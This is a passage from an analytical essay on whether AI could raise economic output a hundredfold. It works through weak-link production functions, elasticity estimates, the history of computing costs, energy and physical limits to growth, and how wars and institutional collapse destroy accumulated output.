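Here *Y* is output, *X* and *Z* are the amounts of the two inputs, and *a* and *b* are constants for how much each input matters. If σ is 0.5, both (σ − 1)/σ and σ/(σ − 1) equal −1, so the equation becomes:

1/*Y* = *a*/*X* + *b*/*Z*

Multiplying by *Y* gives two terms that add up to 1. In a competitive market, these are the shares of total cost that go to *X* and *Z*. Call the first share *s*. If *X* becomes unlimited and *Z* stays the same, *a*/*X* falls to zero, and 1/*Y* falls to 1 − *s* times its old value. Output therefore rises by this factor:

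1/(1 − *s*)

An unlimited supply of an input that accounts for 2 percent of cost multiplies output by only 1.02. If the input accounts for 30 percent of cost, the multiple is 1.4, and a hundredfold gain requires a share of 99 percent.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives the general version, in which the ceiling is 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

| Share of cost | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
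|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 30 percent | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |
| 90 percent | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99 percent | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

When σ is exactly one, output has no ceiling. As with the price of light, multiplying *X* by *m* multiplies output by *m*ˢ. But output can still grow extremely slowly as *X* increases. If the share *s* is 2 percent, a hundredfold gain in output would take 10¹⁰⁰ times as much *X*, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

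Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2 percent of US output. They also consider AI that does unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely at a computer, which they assume accounts for a third of output. Output would then rise by a factor of 1.5 if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by a factor of less than 1.2 if it is 0.3.

This is a serious problem for Williams's GCI. Even if the platform made all thinking free, physical work such as pouring concrete would remain. The calculation leaves out discoveries, and better thinking could lead to better concrete or to robots that pour it. But the large gain would then come from improving the other inputs, which faster group thinking doesn't guarantee.

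The formula also keeps the output of the other tasks fixed, but people whose work AI took over could move to those tasks, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's full model. In the simplest case, where people do all the work and are equally good at every task, this raises the formula's exponent from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold gain then requires unlimited output in 90 percent of the economy instead of 99 percent. At 0.3, it requires 96 percent instead of 99.998 percent. The ceiling is therefore probably higher than the table suggests, but a hundredfold gain still requires AI to take over nearly all of the economy.

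### What the elasticity is

Economists have mostly estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, and the estimates Jones and Tonetti cite are all below one. Gechert and colleagues argue for an average of 0.3 in a review of the literature, Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7.

The elasticity between tasks should be lower still. When wages rise, a company can do somewhat less of the tasks that need people, or it can buy machines to take over some of those tasks. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour include both responses, while σ in the weak-link formula covers only the first. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper limits on σ and use 0.3.

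By the same reasoning, capital can replace labour more easily than a σ of 0.3 implies, as long as companies keep finding new tasks to automate. Jones and Tonetti make the convenient assumption that σ never changes, but the estimates of σ come from economies where roughly two thirds of income went to workers, and they may not hold when machines do 95 percent of tasks. If machines eventually did every task, human labour would no longer be a weak link.

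### Seven trillion times cheaper

Computing is the best historical test because no other input has become so much cheaper. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) extended the approach he had used for light. He defined one unit of computing speed as that of a person who, working by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80.

Computing improved slowly at first. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk with its adding machine was about six times as fast as one without. Even in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan at addition. But after about 1945, computing power per dollar grew by an average of 45 percent a year. Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion, or 12.9 orders of magnitude. *Twenty-first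 century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that costs kept falling quickly after that, although more slowly since the mid-2010s.

Output has grown far less than computing power. Jones reports in a 2026 essay that US growth has been stable at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, which compounds to about 20-fold, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. Computers can account for only part of that growth. He adds that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

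The small rise in output doesn't by itself show that the elasticity is below one. Even if the elasticity were exactly one and computers' share of income stayed at 3 percent, making calculations 7 trillion times cheaper would have raised output only about 2.4-fold.

The share of income that goes to computers is a better test. It should stay constant if the elasticity is one and fall if the elasticity is lower. Jones and Tonetti report that it rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent of US business income in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Businesses now use vastly more computing than in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it, as we would expect if the weak link is elsewhere.

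The longer record fits a simple weak-link story less well. Nordhaus estimates that computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000. In 1900, the share of calculating machines was only about a twentieth of its 1945 level. The share rose several hundredfold in a century while the price of computing collapsed. If people had kept using machines only to add up ledgers, the share would have shrunk to almost nothing. Instead they found new uses, such as designing aircraft, forecasting the weather and sending messages, which were worth more than the savings on the old ones, at least until about 2000.

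### Whether the bottleneck moves

Jones and Tonetti agree that new uses matter most. They calculate that if US businesses had used machines only for the tasks machines already did in 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. When machines improve only at a fixed set of tasks, the tasks they don't do soon limit growth.

The number is quite fragile because it relies on ChatGPT's answers about when each task became automated. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the lower estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Automation's contribution to past growth also depends on how it is defined. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the same researchers, puts it at around half. By another definition in the paper, it is zero, because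 a company switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, and the benefit comes later as the machine improves.

They then simulate the future, letting automation speed up both the discovery of ideas and the production of goods. If machines keep improving at the pace of the whole private economy, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than with constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

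The hundredfold gain therefore depends on the last few tasks. In the slower simulation, it makes almost no difference for about 75 years whether 3 percent of tasks will always need people or none will. An economy heading for a permanent ceiling would look much like one heading for explosive growth, so we can't tell from today's growth rate which one we are in.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts that there will be weak links after 2030 but expects few of them to involve human labour, and describes the constraints on robots as mainly ordinary hardware engineering. Bayesian Investor also suggests that people may keep some jobs, such as caring for patients with dementia or playing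 sports, but that a business empire can expand without those jobs.

If the tasks that only people can do aren't inputs to anything else, they can't hold back the production of steel or computers. A factory with human workers needs kindergartens for their children, for example, but a robot factory doesn't. These tasks can still limit how well off people feel, though. Someone who mainly wants a patient nurse for her father won't be a hundred times better off because steel is a hundred times cheaper.

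The pressure to remove a bottleneck also grows as everything around it gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues expect this to happen with any cognitive tasks that still require humans. If computing costs fall as they estimate, an AI task that costs $1 billion now would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. A company that can buy everything else that cheaply has a strong reason to automate human work that still costs $200 an hour. But the attempt may fail, and a law that requires a human signature won't disappear just because the signature has become expensive.

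Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks, so a tractor counts as a new way to till soil, not a new task. They point out that if every task is essential, adding one can even lower output, because it is another thing that can go wrong. They considered letting people invent new goods with their own tasks, but left this for later work because it made the model much more complicated. This seems like a significant omission, since computers became valuable largely through goods that nobody could buy in 1900. The model probably understates how far people can get around a weak link by switching to new goods.

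### How far growth could go

Bayesian Investor expects energy to become a more important limit than labour. Energy accounts for perhaps 5 percent of the world's spending. If its supply stopped growing while everything else became unlimited, and the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, output could rise at most 20-fold. With five times as much energy, or machines that need a fifth as much for the same work, the limit would be 100-fold.

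Solar power could supply far more energy than people use today. The physicist Tom Murphy calculates on his blog Do the Math that solar panels with 20 percent efficiency on all the world's land could supply about 7,000 trillion watts. People now use about 20 trillion. Supplying five times that much would take panels on about 1.4 percent of the land, and a hundred times would take about 29 percent.

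Energy use can't grow at a steady percentage for very long. Murphy writes in Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* that at 2 percent a year, we would need the output of every star in the Milky Way within 2,500 years. That figure seems to come from the 2.3 percent rate he uses on his blog, since 2 percent growth would take closer to 2,900 years. Long before then, the waste heat would boil the oceans, whatever the energy source.

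GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky makes a similar argument about the whole economy in *This Can't Go On*. Growth of 2 percent a year for 8,200 years would multiply the economy by about 3 × 10⁷⁰. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and the next large galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, too far to reach in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support more than one economy the size of today's. Karnofsky says this is imaginable, but thinks it much more likely that we will run out of new insights and resources first.

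*More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* (Karnofsky, 2021) discusses an objection from many readers that value doesn't have to depend on matter. They argued that people could keep getting more creative, and so raise the quality of life without using more material. A better song doesn't need more material, and a better drug may contain the same number of atoms as the drug it replaces. For the next few centuries, this seems a good reply to anyone who thinks that growth in value requires equal growth in mining.

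It is less convincing over 8,200 years. A listener has only so many hours and can enjoy a song only so much. We would have to mean something quite different by value to call the billionth improvement worth as much as all of today's civilisation. Murphy also accepts that efficiency and services can partly separate economic growth from physical growth, but argues that this has limits too.

In *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021), David Manheim and Anders Sandberg argue from current physics that we can reach only a finite part of the universe, because light has a finite speed and distant galaxies are receding. A finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information, so it can be arranged in only a finite number of distinguishable ways. If each arrangement has a finite value, there is a maximum value that no society can exceed.

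The argument seems right, given its assumptions, but it doesn't establish how large the maximum is. The number of ways to arrange a set of atoms is far greater than the number of atoms. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible combinations, and 300 switches have more combinations than the observable universe has atoms. So one could accept that value is finite and still think it could exceed one present-day economy per atom. To get from Manheim and Sandberg's conclusion to Karnofsky's, we also need a view about how much better one arrangement can be than another.

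None of these limits is close enough to rule out a hundredfold gain, though they are a good argument against growth that continues forever. At 2 percent growth a year, a hundredfold gain takes 233 years, a small fraction of 8,200. The sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as people now use, which leaves room for 13 orders of magnitude of growth within our solar system even if we never use energy more efficiently.

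### Losing what has accumulated

A stock can also shrink, and the weak-link equation implies that losing an input can lower output far more than gaining more of it can raise output. If an input has 2 percent of total cost and an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply raises output by 2 percent, but cutting the supply to a hundredth lowers output by two thirds. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may therefore slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks. For example, someone who used AI to hack the financial system would need to break only one link.

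Wars destroy accumulated value. Thomas Piketty estimated that the capital of France and Germany was worth six or seven years of national income before the First World War and only two or three by 1950. Physical destruction caused less than half of this fall. Much of the rest came from low saving, lost foreign investments and lower prices for surviving assets.

Knowledge can survive the destruction of buildings. Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002) found that most of the Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War regained their former rank by size within about 15 years. The survivors still knew how to build and run a city, and Japan still had a working government.

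The collapse of institutions can be worse for output than the loss of buildings. Russia's output fell by roughly 40 percent in the 1990s, although no army had destroyed its factories and its workers had much the same skills as before. Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer attributed part of the decline in the former Soviet Union to "disorganization". Central planners had told each factory whom to supply, and when they stopped, a tractor plant might lose its only source of one part. This is some of the best evidence that connections between people matter. However, output fell by less than a factor of two, so rebuilding those connections could bring back what Russia had lost but wouldn't produce a hundredfold gain.

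Better coordination also doesn't help when a group is working toward something harmful. During China's Great Leap Forward, the government moved hundreds of millions of farmers into communes. Local officials competed to report impossible harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports. At least 15 million people died in the famine that followed, and many estimates are more than twice as high. The communes were very effective at getting people to act together, but hardly anyone could safely say the harvest reports were false.

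Yang and Sandberg conclude that groups rarely do well when most members blindly follow others. They also describe an experiment in which a committed minority of about 25 percent could change a group's conventions. They see such minorities as useful for raising the alarm about neglected dangers, as scientists did with the ozone layer. But a minority committed to a bad idea could presumably change a group's conventions too, so a platform that spreads ideas more easily also needs a way to stop bad ones.

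Yang and Sandberg want to use collective intelligence mainly to prevent catastrophes, and how much this would gain depends on how likely catastrophes are. If the risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 0.1 percent a year, we have a 79 percent chance of surviving the 233 years that ordinary growth takes to produce a hundredfold gain. Eliminating the risk would then raise the expected value of the economy at the end of that period about 1.3-fold. If the risk were 2 percent a year, our chance of surviving would be less than 1 percent, and eliminating the risk would raise the expected value more than a hundredfold.
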